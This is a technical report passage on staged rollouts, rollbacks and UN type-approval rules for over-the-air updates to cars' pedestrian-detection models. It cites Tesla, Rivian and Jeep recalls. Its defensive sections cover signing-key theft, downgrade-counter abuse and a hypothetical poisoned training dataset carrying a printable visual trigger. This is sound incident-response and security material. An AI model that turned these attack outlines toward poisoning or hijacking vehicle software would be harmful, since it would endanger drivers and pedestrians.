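A staged rollout limits harm only if the carmaker can stop it quickly and repair the cars that already have the new version. Several carmakers have had to do this, and their recall filings show how long each step took.

### Four faulty releases

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent release 10.3 of its driver-assistance software to customers in an early-access programme. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 11,728 cars ran the release. When a car woke from a standby mode, two of its chips could lose contact, which made the neural networks that process video run irregularly. The networks sometimes gave other vehicles a negative speed, which set off false collision warnings and emergency braking.

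Customers began reporting the fault on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not installed it. In affected cars, Tesla disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By 12 November every affected car had the fix. Tesla had received 39 reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes. Because the fault lay in the link between two chips, tests of the networks' weights alone would have missed it. The example carmaker should therefore also test version 9 in cars that have just come out of standby.

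On 13 November 2023, Rivian sent out update 2023.42, which stalled during installation and left the central screens blank. Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious* quotes a post in which software chief Wassym Bensaid blamed "a fat finger" for the release of a build with the wrong security certificates. A different build had passed beta testing. A check that compared the package's hash with the hash in the test record would probably have blocked the release.

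Rivian noticed the problem and cancelled the update within two hours, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023). By then 1,463 vehicles had installed it. Owners had to start the installation themselves, which probably kept the number down. Green Car Reports explained that the vehicles could still drive because Rivian separates safety-critical systems from infotainment. However, drivers could lose the defroster controls. Rivian sent a corrected update, 2023.42.02, on 15 November, and all 1,463 vehicles had it four days later.

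Jeep's October 2025 update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids was more dangerous. It changed the software of the telematics module, which handles the car's mobile connection. Afterwards the module could fail to communicate fully with the hybrid control processor, which could then reset while the car was being driven and cut power to the wheels. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 vehicles, and the Canadian notice, *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025), lists 1,707. One owner told The Drive that she couldn't get out of her neighbourhood without the car losing power.

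FCA US, Jeep's parent company, opened its investigation on 14 October, although it had complaints dating from 10 October. NHTSA phoned the same day to say it had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US then prevented the power loss by making an interim change to a policy on its servers, although the Canadian notice describes this fix as an over-the-air software update. The company knew of no crashes. It was still developing the final repair when it filed its report on 17 October.

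On 10 April 2026, Tesla engineers learned that a company test car running version 2026.8.6 had been slow to show its rear-view camera image after starting. The delay could last up to 11 seconds. Tesla stopped the release that day and sent out a fix the next, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) covers 218,868 cars, all with the older Hardware 3 computer. That is about nine times as many cars as in the Jeep case. By 21 May, almost six weeks later, more than 99.92% had the fix, leaving at most about 175 cars without it.

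### What has to be ready before the release

The example carmaker needs an earlier version of the model that has been tested with the rest of the cars' current software and can be sent back to them. It also needs a duty engineer with the authority to halt a release at any hour without a meeting. The release board should have to approve a restart, because an unnecessary halt delays the update by a day or so, while a mistaken restart could injure someone.

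The carmaker must know which model each car is running. According to TNW (2026), UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to be able to say which software version is on each vehicle. A list of cars that were offered version 9 is not enough, because some will have refused it or failed to install it. Rivian identified its 1,463 vehicles from records of completed installations. The example carmaker can use the signed manifests that its cars send to the Director, with the hash of the weights beside each version number.

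Some faults also cut the carmaker off from the car. A March bulletin from Mercedes-Benz (2026) describes a software update that could leave a control unit unable to register with the company's servers. The repair required a workshop diagnostic tool. If version 9 broke the connection in 400 cars, workshops could repair them in a day or two, but repairing all 400,000 at 2,000 cars a day would take 200 days.

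The carmaker can reduce this risk by never changing the gateway's connection software in the same release as the camera model. Then, if the camera computer won't start, the gateway can still download replacement software for it. The gateway also needs its own small recovery program, stored in memory that updates don't change. If a car won't start at all, the carmaker needs technicians who can travel to it with a signed package on a USB stick.

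### Detecting the fault and halting the campaign

Complaints are easier to interpret when a computer matches them with each car's software version. Suppose 40,000 of the 400,000 example cars run version 9 and the carmaker receives 20 complaints of sudden braking in a day. If the version made no difference, about two would come from cars with version 9. Twelve from those cars would be a strong reason to halt the release, even if each complaint seemed to be caused by a dirty camera. The carmaker should include posts in owners' forums and complaints to regulators, since both NHTSA and the Canadian authorities noticed discussion of the Jeep fault online.

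Withdrawing the package from the server doesn't stop cars that have already downloaded it. Suppose the carmaker finds the fault two days after starting to expand the release to 100,000 cars:

| State of the car | Cars | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has not downloaded version 9 | 340,000 | The Director stops offering it |
| Has downloaded version 9 but still runs version 8 | 20,000 | The car checks with the Director before switching, learns of the halt and deletes the package |
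| Runs version 9 | 40,000 | The carmaker puts the car in a safe state and then repairs it |

The second row depends on the carmaker designing cars to check with the Director before installing an update. A car in an underground garage can't contact the Director, so it should stay on version 8 until it can. The Director's instructions should also expire quickly, perhaps after a day. Otherwise an attacker who wanted the faulty version to spread could block news of the halt while cars kept installing it.

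### Putting affected cars in a safe state

Whether the carmaker should switch off a faulty function depends on how it fails. Tesla's cars were braking for no reason, so disabling emergency braking removed the danger until the fix arrived. Switching off a pedestrian detector that misses too many people would instead add danger, because the cars would no longer brake for the people it does detect. Suppose that in one month the 40,000 cars meet 100 situations in which only automatic braking would prevent a collision. Version 8 would brake in 90 of them and the faulty version 9 in 80. Switching the function off would raise the number of collisions from 20 to 100, so the carmaker should leave version 9 running until it can replace it.

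An attacker who gained control of the remote switch could disable pedestrian braking in every car. The car should therefore accept a command from the switch only with a valid signature, apply it only when parked, and show the driver a warning. The carmaker could also require two people to sign any command that affects more than, say, 1,000 cars.

When software can't make the car safe in time, the carmaker has to rely on the driver. NHTSA warned that some Volvo hybrids and electric cars could lose all braking while going downhill. According to CBT News, the suspected cause was a software version that only dealers could install, so carmakers need a halt procedure for workshop updates too. CBT News reported that Volvo had advised drivers to avoid two driving modes until they had the fix, but NHTSA said in its notice that Volvo had advised owners not to drive the car at all. An owner who saw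 only the milder advice could have kept driving, so the carmaker should agree on one instruction with the regulator before anyone publishes it.

### Returning to version 8 under a higher number

The carmaker then has to choose between sending the old version and sending a corrected one. Tesla and Rivian each corrected faults within two days, but those faults were in ordinary software. Retraining a faulty model such as version 9 and repeating its tests could take weeks, so the old version is usually the better choice, provided its known weakness (for version 8, driving at night) is less dangerous than the new fault.

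Protection against downgrade attacks also blocks rollbacks, because a rollback and an attack both send the car an older file with a valid signature. A car at release counter 9 refuses version 8, whose counter is 8. If the carmaker turned this check off to allow the rollback, an attacker could install an older version too.

The usual solution is to release the old model again as the newest update. The weights don't change, but the release counter goes up:

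| Release counter | Camera model | Brake thresholds | Response of a car at counter 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Version 8 | Set for version 8 | Refuses it |
| 9 | Version 9 | Set for version 9 | Already runs it |
| 10 | Version 8 again | Set for version 8 | Accepts it |
| 11 | Version 10, the corrected model | Set for version 10 | Accepts it |

Once a car has installed release 10, it refuses releases 8 and 9, so an attacker can't reinstall the faulty release 9. The next model must use counter 11 or higher.

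Uptane keeps the counter in the signed metadata, so the version 8 package can stay unchanged, with the same hash and test results. If a car still has that package in its spare storage slot, it needs only the new metadata and can switch to version 8 at the next stop. Otherwise, each car has to download one gigabyte, which adds up to 40 terabytes for all 40,000 cars.

The Director can't start this rollback alone, because the Image repository also has to list version 8 with counter 10, and that entry must be signed with the offline keys. The carmaker can have the key holders sign it before version 9 goes out, so that it doesn't have to find them during an emergency. But it must not publish the entry until a rollback is needed, because once the entry is in the Image repository, an intruder who controls the Director could move the whole fleet back to version 8.

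Re-releasing version 8 also brings back any security weakness that version 9 fixed. An attacker who knows that weakness might send false accident reports to trigger a rollback, so the carmaker should look for supporting clips or reproduce the fault before rolling back. If attackers are already exploiting the weakness, it may be safer to keep version 9 and restrict the faulty function.

For a single car in a workshop, the carmaker could instead sign permission to install an older version. The permission should name the car, expire within hours and work only once, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. For thousands of cars, reissuing the older model with a higher counter is simpler, but it can confuse staff because a car on release 10 then has an older model than one on release 9. Engineers should therefore search for affected cars by the hash of the weights instead of by release number.

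The rollback should also have a short staged release. Sending it to 500 cars first would show whether the package fails to install, and would delay the other 39,500 by only a few hours.

### When the rest of the car has moved on

Restoring the old weights doesn't necessarily restore the old behaviour. If the carmaker restored version 8 but left the brake computer with the lower thresholds set for version 9, the car would brake for weak detections, including shadows and signs. If the brake computer checked for matching versions, it would instead ignore the camera, and the car would have no automatic braking for pedestrians. The carmaker therefore has to roll back the thresholds along with the model, and give them a higher counter too.

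Maps can cause a similar mismatch. In an August bulletin, Rivian (2023) said that the driver-assistance module in some trucks could not receive updated high-definition maps, which could make the Highway Assist feature worse over time. Rivian updated the module's firmware to fix this. A carmaker could create the same problem by rolling back a driving model and its supporting code to a version that predates a change in map format.

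An update can also change stored data in a way that nobody planned to reverse. For example, version 9 might convert the camera's calibration file to a format that version 8 can't read. Version 8 would still work in a test car that had never run version 9, so testing there would miss the problem. The carmaker should update test cars to version 9, drive them for several days and then roll them back. It should also test the rollback on cars built since version 9 came out, because they may have a type of camera that version 8 has never used.

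### Finding the cause and telling owners

A rollback can destroy evidence, so before it starts, the carmaker should save the affected cars' logs and clips and set aside a few camera computers that still run version 9. Engineers should start looking for the cause while the rollback is under way. They should first compare the hash of the weights in those computers with the released hash. If the two differ, the fault arose during delivery or in the car. If they match, the carmaker approved a faulty model, and engineers should examine the tests, the conversion and the training data.

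Owners need to know what to do long before engineers have a solution. Rivian began emailing and texting owners the day after its faulty release and sending app messages a day later. Recall law also requires formal notices, which can be slow. FCA US planned to start notifying owners around 25 November, more than six weeks after the first complaints. Its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, gave a number owners could call to sign up for an alert when the repair was available.

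In its first message, the example carmaker should state whether the car is safe to drive, which function doesn't work and whether the owner has to do anything. The message should appear on the dashboard as well as in the app, since the driver may not be the registered owner. The carmaker also has to keep trying to update the last few cars. If the same share missed the repair as in Tesla's 2026 case, up to 32 of the 40,000 would still run version 9 after almost six weeks.

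### Has anyone attacked a fleet this way?

The Tesla, Rivian and Jeep releases were mistakes, and there is no publicly known case of a malicious update reaching a whole fleet of cars. But Kaspersky researchers have shown that one is plausible. According to ohsem.me (2025), they gained full control of the computers behind a carmaker's connected services and found a command that let them load altered firmware onto the cars' telematics units. From there they could reach systems such as the engine and transmission.

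Two other cases raised suspicions about remote control. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, Britain investigated whether the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could disable its buses remotely and concluded in January 2026 that this was technically possible, but found no evidence of such sabotage. In Russia, hundreds of Porsches became undriveable after their satellite alarm systems failed (The Moscow Times, *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars*, 2025). The reports attributed the failures to lost satellite connections, not an update.

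The lack of known attacks is only modestly reassuring, because a carmaker might mistake a backdoor for an ordinary defect, replace the model and never learn that someone had planted it.

### Responding to a stolen signing key

If someone steals the key that signs the Image repository's list, the package in the cars may be perfectly sound. The urgent task is to make the cars stop trusting the key:

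1. The carmaker halts all releases and blocks every use of the stolen key.
2. The holders of the root keys sign a new Root file that removes the stolen key and adds a replacement.
3. The carmaker signs its current list of packages with the replacement key, because cars with the new Root file will reject the old signature.
4. Investigators compare everything signed with the old key against the release records, going back to the last date when the key was certainly safe.
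5. They search the cars' manifests for hashes of packages that the carmaker never released.

A car that has been parked since before the theft still trusts the old key, so the carmaker has to count the cars that have received the new Root file. ECUs that use partial verification skip Root files, so they need a separate software update, signed with a key that they trust and the thief doesn't have.

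If the thief also controlled the Director, they could use downgrade protection against the carmaker by giving a malicious package the highest release counter the car can store. The car would then refuse every genuine update as outdated. Limiting how far the counter can rise in one update would prevent this.

A car that has installed a malicious package may send false reports, such as version 9's hash while it runs something else. The carmaker therefore needs a measurement of the installed software from the protected start-up program or the HSM, and may have to reinstall the software in a workshop. An attacker who has stolen enough root keys to sign a new Root file can sign one that competes with the carmaker's. The carmaker then can't safely replace the keys over the air, and every car might need a workshop visit.

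### Tracing a poisoned dataset to the cars

When training data has been poisoned, the carmaker stops every training job that uses it, because replacing keys does not fix the data. It keeps a copy of the data as evidence and finds out when the false clips or labels first appeared. It then searches the training records for every model trained on them.

Suppose investigators find 250 false labels in dataset d1a7, which the carmaker used to train version 9. Searching for d1a7 alone would miss other datasets that contain the same labels, since each dataset has its own hash. The investigators have to search the lists of individual files inside every dataset. Besides models that started from version 9's weights, they have to include any dataset that an affected model helped to label. The result might look like this:

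| Model | Connection to the false labels | Cars running it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detection, version 9 | Trained on d1a7 | 40,000 | Send version 8 as release 10 |
| Pedestrian detection, draft of version 10 | Started from version 9's weights | 0 | Discard it |
| Lane detection, version 5 | Trained on another dataset with the same labels | 120,000 | Return to version 4 if its data is clean; otherwise restrict the function |
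| Pedestrian detection, version 8 | Trained before the labels arrived | 360,000 | Keep it, but check the same labeller's earlier work |

The investigation began with pedestrian detection, but in this example three times as many cars run the affected lane model as run version 9. The lane model may not have learned anything harmful from the labels, so the carmaker should test it with the suspected trigger, and act sooner if the model can steer the car.

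The carmaker also has to decide how much to tell the public. If it describes the trigger while 40,000 cars still respond to it, anyone could print the pattern and put it up beside a crossing. It can tell owners that pedestrian braking may fail and that they need the update, give regulators the full details in confidence, and publish the pattern once nearly all the cars have the replacement.

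## Getting updates approved under UN and European rules

The regulators who receive confidential reports of attacks also decide which cars a company may sell. In Europe and many other countries, a carmaker can't sell a new type of car until a government authority has confirmed that it meets the rules, which is called type approval. The approval describes the car as it was at the time, but a wireless update can change the car years later. If an authority approved the example car with version 8 of the pedestrian model, the carmaker has to work out whether the approval still holds with version 9.

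Most of the technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body hosted by UNECE. According to a European Commission proposal published by the Council of the European Union, countries that joined a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so European carmakers can design to one set of regulations. UN Regulation No. 155 covers protection against cyberattacks, and No. 156 covers software updates. No. 185, on automated driving systems, is not yet in force.

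### Protection against attacks: Regulation No. 155

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets requirements for the manufacturer and for each type of vehicle. The manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system, which an authority audits before issuing a certificate that lasts up to three years. Under paragraph 7.2, the system must cover development, production and the years after production. The manufacturer must have processes for finding and treating risks, testing its protections, keeping its risk assessments current and responding to attacks, and must show how it manages risks from suppliers and service providers.

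Under paragraph 7.3, which covers the vehicle type, the carmaker identifies the critical parts, assesses the risks to them, protects them, and tests the protections before the authority grants approval. Under paragraph 7.4, it reports to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The example carmaker could use that report to disclose 250 false labels found in its dataset, but an attack that had already reached 40,000 cars would justify calling the authority the same day.

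Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval authority. The labelling contractor therefore never deals with the authority. The carmaker has to identify the risks the contractor brings and pass security requirements on to the contractor, for example in a contract. The contract could require a second person to approve every label change, and it could also let the carmaker inspect the logs. Without access to the logs, the carmaker could not show an auditor whether the contractor had followed the two-person rule.

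### Weights as software: Regulation No. 156

Regulation No. 156, as reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction". Model weights are digital data inside the camera computer, so on a plain reading they are software, and a carmaker that stored them in a separate data file would still have to follow the update rules. The definition of a software update also includes changes to configuration parameters, which would cover the new brake thresholds in version 9.

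The same definition leaves out the driving clips and labels, because they aren't part of any system in the car.

To get approval under this regulation, a carmaker first needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS). It submits documents describing the system and a signed declaration, using the form in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). The authority then assesses the company's processes and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It can check the processes again at any time and withdraw the certificate if they no longer comply. The carmaker must tell the authority about any change that affects the certificate. If the certificate expires, existing approvals remain valid, so the 400,000 cars would keep theirs, but the carmaker would need a current certificate to apply for approval of a new vehicle type.

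The table lists the main company requirements and evidence that the example carmaker could show for version 9.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Evidence for version 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1.1.2 | Identify every software version of an approved system, with data for checking its integrity | Hashes of package e952 and of the package for the newer camera computer |
| 7.1.1.5 | Identify how the updated system depends on others | A record that the brake computer needs new thresholds |
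| 7.1.1.6 and 7.1.1.7 | Identify the target vehicles and confirm compatibility before release | A list of cars by camera computer, from their signed manifests |
| 7.1.1.8 to 7.1.1.10 | Assess effects on approvals, functions and safe operation | A dated assessment with the names of those who made it |
| 7.1.2.5 | Record the update's purpose, effects, conditions for installation and test results | One release file for each package |
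| 7.1.3.1 and 7.1.3.2 | Protect updates from manipulation before and during the update process | Release records, approvals for use of the signing key, and the design of the update server |
| 7.1.3.3 | Use appropriate methods to verify and validate functionality and code | Regression tests and results from shadow mode |
| 7.1.4.2 | Have a skilled person present or in control if an over-the-air update needs one | Confirmation that the camera doesn't need recalibrating |

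The regulation leaves the technical methods to the carmaker. Paragraph 7.2.1.1 requires carmakers to protect an update's authenticity and integrity to "reasonably prevent" compromise, but it doesn't name signatures, HSMs or Uptane. The regulation's definition of integrity data allows simple checksums. These reveal accidental damage, but an attacker can easily alter a file so that its checksum still matches. A carmaker that lists checksums in its records could therefore still need signatures to satisfy the rest of the regulation.

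Audits under both regulations involve a review of the management system and interviews with the people concerned, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. The UN also has non-mandatory guidance on what to show auditors. An April 2026 revision suggests demonstrating compliance through documents, presentations and audits, with support from the update standard ISO 24089, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents.

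An auditor could pick version 9 and ask who approved it, which file the testers examined, which cars received it and why the carmaker thought the approval still applied. The signed records described earlier would answer most of these questions. Authorities must also test a vehicle to verify that the carmaker has implemented the measures it documented. The carmaker must keep the supporting material for at least ten years after it stops making that vehicle type.

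### Installing the update and telling the user

Paragraph 7.2.2 contains the rules for over-the-air updates. If an installation fails or stops halfway, the car has to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The car needs enough power for the update and a possible recovery, and it has to check the preconditions before the update starts. If installing the update while driving could be unsafe, the carmaker has to ensure that the car can't be driven during the installation. The two storage slots and the parked-car check in the example would meet these requirements.

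Before installation, the user must be able to find out the purpose of the update, any changes to the car's functions, how long installation will take, what won't work during it and what they need to do. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what changed. The notice for version 9 could state that the car should detect pedestrians better at night, and that automatic braking for pedestrians will be unavailable during installation.

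These paragraphs require that the vehicle user be informed, but not that the user consent. They also define "vehicle user" broadly enough to include a fleet manager's employee, a technician or an employee of the carmaker. A notice to a rental fleet's manager might therefore satisfy the rule without reaching the driver.

A larger gap concerns updates that install correctly but then malfunction. Tesla's 2021 release installed normally but then made cars brake for no reason, so a rule about failed or interrupted installations wouldn't have helped. Paragraph 7 doesn't require a staged rollout, a shadow test or the ability to return a whole fleet to an earlier model. General EU vehicle law still requires manufacturers to correct dangerous cars, but Regulation No. 156 doesn't require them to prepare the correction in advance.

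### When the rules apply in the EU

The table gives the Vehicle Certification Agency's dates for ordinary production of cars, vans, lorries and buses.

| Date | Cybersecurity (No. 155) | Software updates (No. 156) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2022 | New whole-vehicle approvals | New whole-vehicle approvals, if the maker's updates affect approved characteristics after registration |
| 7 July 2024 | Existing approvals | All new whole-vehicle approvals |
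| 7 July 2026 | No further step | New complete vehicles, if the maker's updates affect approved characteristics after registration |
| 7 July 2029 | No further step | New completed vehicles |

A "completed" vehicle is one that a second company finishes, such as a van chassis to which a bodybuilder adds a refrigerated box. Makers of small series had until July 2024 for new approvals and July 2026 for existing ones.

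The July 2026 step matters most for wireless model updates. Before it, a carmaker with an older approval could keep selling the same type of car without approval under No. 156. From then on, the carmaker needs that approval to sell new complete cars in the EU if its updates change something that an authority approved.

### Software identifiers and the 01 series

Authorities and vehicle inspectors use the RXSWIN to tell which approved software a car has. It identifies the software relevant to one approval. The X stands for the number of the regulation, so R79SWIN refers to steering under Regulation No. 79. The carmaker keeps a register that links each RXSWIN to software versions and their hashes or checksums, and an inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. Because the RXSWIN is only a label, an intruder who could change it might make altered software look approved.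 The regulation therefore requires protection against unauthorised changes to it.

The original version of No. 156 let a carmaker omit RXSWINs from the vehicle if it declared the software versions to the authority and updated the declaration with every change. According to the interpretation in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the revised version (the 01 series of amendments) requires a carmaker that updates registered cars to have an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during the update process, unless it plans no updates for that system. The same document proposes dropping the duty to declare each new version.

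A SUMS certificate will also have to name the series it covers, because a company may need to change its processes to meet the 01 series. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records that the World Forum recommended wording for this in November 2025 and sent it to a vote.

Governments have disagreed about who should issue the certificates. Germany reported a case in which one authority issued the certificate and another granted the type approval, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. It proposed that the same authority do both. Britain replied that this would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities, because a management system covers the whole company. It suggested better exchange of information instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, both countries later joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a May 2026 proposal on the subject.

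Germany's concern is relevant to retrained models. If one authority audits the example carmaker's update process and another approves its braking system, the auditor may never see how version 9 brakes. The authority that approves the braking system may never learn how the carmaker decided that version 9 needed no new approval.

### Does version 9 affect an approval?

UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. Version 9 sends its detections to the braking system, so the carmaker must assess whether the update affects that system's approval. Under paragraphs 7.1.1.8 and 7.1.1.9, the carmaker must check whether the update changes any parameter that the authority used to define or approve the system, whether it adds or alters a function, whether any entry in the approval documents needs changing, and whether the old test results still cover the car.

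The regulation doesn't define how much a model can change before the old results no longer apply. On a strict reading, any retraining invalidates them, because the test drivers drove a car with version 8. On a looser reading, they still apply if version 9 uses the same camera and brakes and meets the same performance limits. A draft UN text on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives the strict reading some support. It treats a retrained model as a new system version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment before release under No. 156. However, a fresh assessment doesn't necessarily mean a new approval.

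The outcome may depend on how the carmaker described the system in its original application. If the documents list the model version or its hash, every retraining changes an entry. If they describe only the camera, the function and its operating speeds, the carmaker can often retrain the model without changing them. The second approach gives the carmaker more freedom, but the authority knows less about what it has approved.

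The carmaker should first repeat the braking tests with both conversions of version 9, since the older and newer camera computers might brake at different moments. It can then decide as follows:

| Finding | What the carmaker does | What happens to the RXSWIN |
|---|---|---|
| The approval documents and test results still cover the car | Records its reasons and releases the update | Stays the same, but the register gets the new versions and hashes |
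| An entry or test result no longer applies, and the new tests pass | Asks the authority for an extension of the approval before release | Changes if the authority extends the approval |
| Version 9 fails a required test | Does not release it | Stays the same |
| Version 9 adds a new function, such as steering around pedestrians | Seeks an extension or a new approval, possibly under another regulation | Changes, or the car gets an additional one |

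Planning for an extension is the safer choice for version 9. The release changes both the model's detections and the brake thresholds, so it would be hard to argue that tests of the old combination cover the new one. The authority can accept that the modified car still complies or ask for another test report. The carmaker loses little except time if the authority accepts its view that no extension is necessary.

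Waiting for the authority can lead to more collisions, though. In the earlier example, version 8's weakness at night caused one collision every ten days across the fleet, so a six-week wait would mean about four more. The carmaker should therefore contact the authority while its own tests are still running.

The carmaker should also arrange the rollback at the same stage. A rollback is itself an update that needs an assessment, and completing that assessment before version 9 goes out would save hours in an emergency. If version 9 is faulty and the carmaker reissues version 8 as release 10, the old RXSWIN would again describe the approved software, but the register would need an entry for release 10.

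Passing the approval tests wouldn't show that version 9 had fixed version 8's failures at night, because the pedestrian tests in Regulation No. 152 take place in daylight. Experts who met in Tokyo in November 2026 agreed that night tests with pedestrians are a priority, GlobalAutoRegs reports. They agreed on a timetable for the next version of the regulation to take effect in September 2028, with a transition lasting until 2030 or 2031. Until then, the carmaker has to rely on its own night-time tests.

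Updates for cars already on the road are also difficult to approve, because the approval system was built around new cars. Suppose that half of the example cars belong to a type that the carmaker stopped producing in 2025. An approval normally stops being useful when production ends, but those cars still need updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), proposed changes to No. 152 and a dozen other regulations would let a maker seek separate approvals for the software in registered and new cars, while avoiding duplicate tests where possible. A related version clarifies that a maker can still seek an extension for an update after production ends.

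### Automated driving under Regulation No. 185

The example cars brake automatically but leave the driving to a person. If the carmaker put the same pedestrian model into a self-driving taxi, Regulation No. 185 would become relevant. The World Forum adopted it in June 2026, and according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to enter into force in about a month.

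The UN Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July 2026 and notified the countries in the 1958 agreement on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). They have six months from the notification to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation is adopted and enters into force on the same date. The objection period runs until the end of January 2027, so in early December 2026 the regulation is still legally a draft. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which also require a safety management system.

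Unlike older vehicle rules, No. 185 relies more on management systems, safety arguments and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in a meeting report carried by GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A short list of tests can't cover every possible traffic situation, and a company could train a model to do well on a known list.

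The central document is a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft parallel regulation for countries under a separate 1998 agreement, describes how the safety case links hazards, protections and tests. Authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, and would assess whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible. The system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

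Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which has to cover the whole life of the driving system. An auditor therefore has reason to ask how a retrained model was developed as well as how it was delivered. The manufacturer also has to monitor its vehicles in service and report on their performance, so a fault in, say, version 9 of a taxi's model could prompt a review of the safety case. The vehicles also need a data recorder, which would help investigators find out which model was in use.

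An earlier draft of the guidance on in-service reports listed a compromised safety-relevant ECU as a reportable incident. A proposed replacement in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would cover any identified cybersecurity threat to such an ECU, including attacks that had not yet succeeded. False labels on a training server might not count until a model trained on them reached a car. The UN could adopt the full guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

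### Disputed and missing provisions on updates

In November 2025, while the regulation was still a draft, Britain proposed deleting a paragraph on validating software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), Britain said the drafting group should have removed the paragraph when it approved an earlier document, Britain's own October draft of provisions on cybersecurity and software updates. Britain was therefore probably tidying up after the group had dealt with updates elsewhere, so the proposal is weak evidence that Britain opposed validation.

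The European Commission's proposals of October 2026 would make a more substantial change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and would explicitly link monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. The emergency plan would make much of the example carmaker's rollback preparation compulsory.

No such duty will take effect soon. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group responsible for No. 185 expects at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029. The proposal would apply only to automated driving systems. A carmaker whose driver-assistance update caused 400,000 cars to brake for shadows would have no equivalent duty under No. 156.

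Other governments have raised narrower problems. Britain pointed out, among other gaps, that there are no rules for reactivating a system after a fault has been cleared or for recording remote shutdowns. Both would matter if a manufacturer switched off automated driving across a fleet and later had to show when each car received the command. Japan wants a separate discussion of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. It sees benefits in flexibility and cost, but worries that investigators will struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

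The British government and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also examined whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. This could avoid repeated assessments when several carmakers buy the same system. But they warned that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Updates would make responsibility even less clear, because a supplier could retrain the model while each carmaker remained responsible for how the model worked with the sensors and brakes in its cars.

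Most governments and the industry nevertheless welcomed the regulation. Canada, China, the EU, Britain and the United States praised the draft in March 2026, and the carmakers' association OICA valued its links between two approval systems. Germany has asked who keeps a vehicle safe if its manufacturer goes out of business and can't meet its duties after the sale. None of these proposals covers this. GlobalAutoRegs lists the question among papers for a May 2026 meeting.

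### The UN working group on AI

The UN regulations say little about how a company trains a model. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* explains that Britain and Germany proposed a working group on AI in 2025, partly because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing the development of AI features in cars. This gap is serious because Regulations No. 155, 156 and 185 all depend on audits.

The World Forum created the group in March 2025 to review existing practice and write guidance. The group's May 2026 draft listed risks across the life of a model. Those in data management included data poisoning and data that no longer matches real conditions. The draft also gave examples of ways to manage each risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a reference document, not a regulation, so a carmaker wouldn't lose an approval just for ignoring it.

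According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, the group said in June 2026 that its draft wasn't finished and asked for more time. It got another year and must now deliver a formal document for the World Forum's June 2027 session. Experts are still drafting the section on risk management. Their outline, according to GlobalAutoRegs, treats data as a safety-relevant engineering artefact and includes traceability. Under that approach, an auditor could ask for the history of the version 9 dataset as well as the test report.

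The participants differ over how much the document should contain:

- An April 2026 catalogue prepared for the group described 23 risks. OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA submitted a version with 14, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In June they asked for further deletions and mergers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
- Britain wanted to add organisational risks, including poor control of changes to AI artefacts, weak management of AI suppliers, and a lack of independence between the people who build a model and those who check it.
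- Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements for datasets, test criteria and processes that continue throughout a vehicle's life, GlobalAutoRegs shows.
- The American carmakers' group AAPC wanted neutral statements of fact that wouldn't pre-empt regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
- The EU reserved the right of governments to write binding requirements whatever the group concluded.

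Britain's additions belong on the list because they match the routes an insider could use to poison the example dataset. A shorter list isn't necessarily weaker, though, since merging two overlapping risks loses nothing.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a more ambitious approach, an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring. Authorities would audit the company's processes so that they would not have to re-approve each model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

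This would suit a carmaker that retrains every month. If each extension took six weeks, the next model would be ready before the authority had finished reviewing the previous one. It would also give auditors a clear reason to examine labels and training jobs. But it would remove one outside check of each individual model, and good processes can still produce a bad model, as the retrained planners in *ContinualDrive* showed. A sensible compromise would be to waive new approval only when a carmaker repeats the relevant tests and sends the authority a case-by-case comparison with the previous model.

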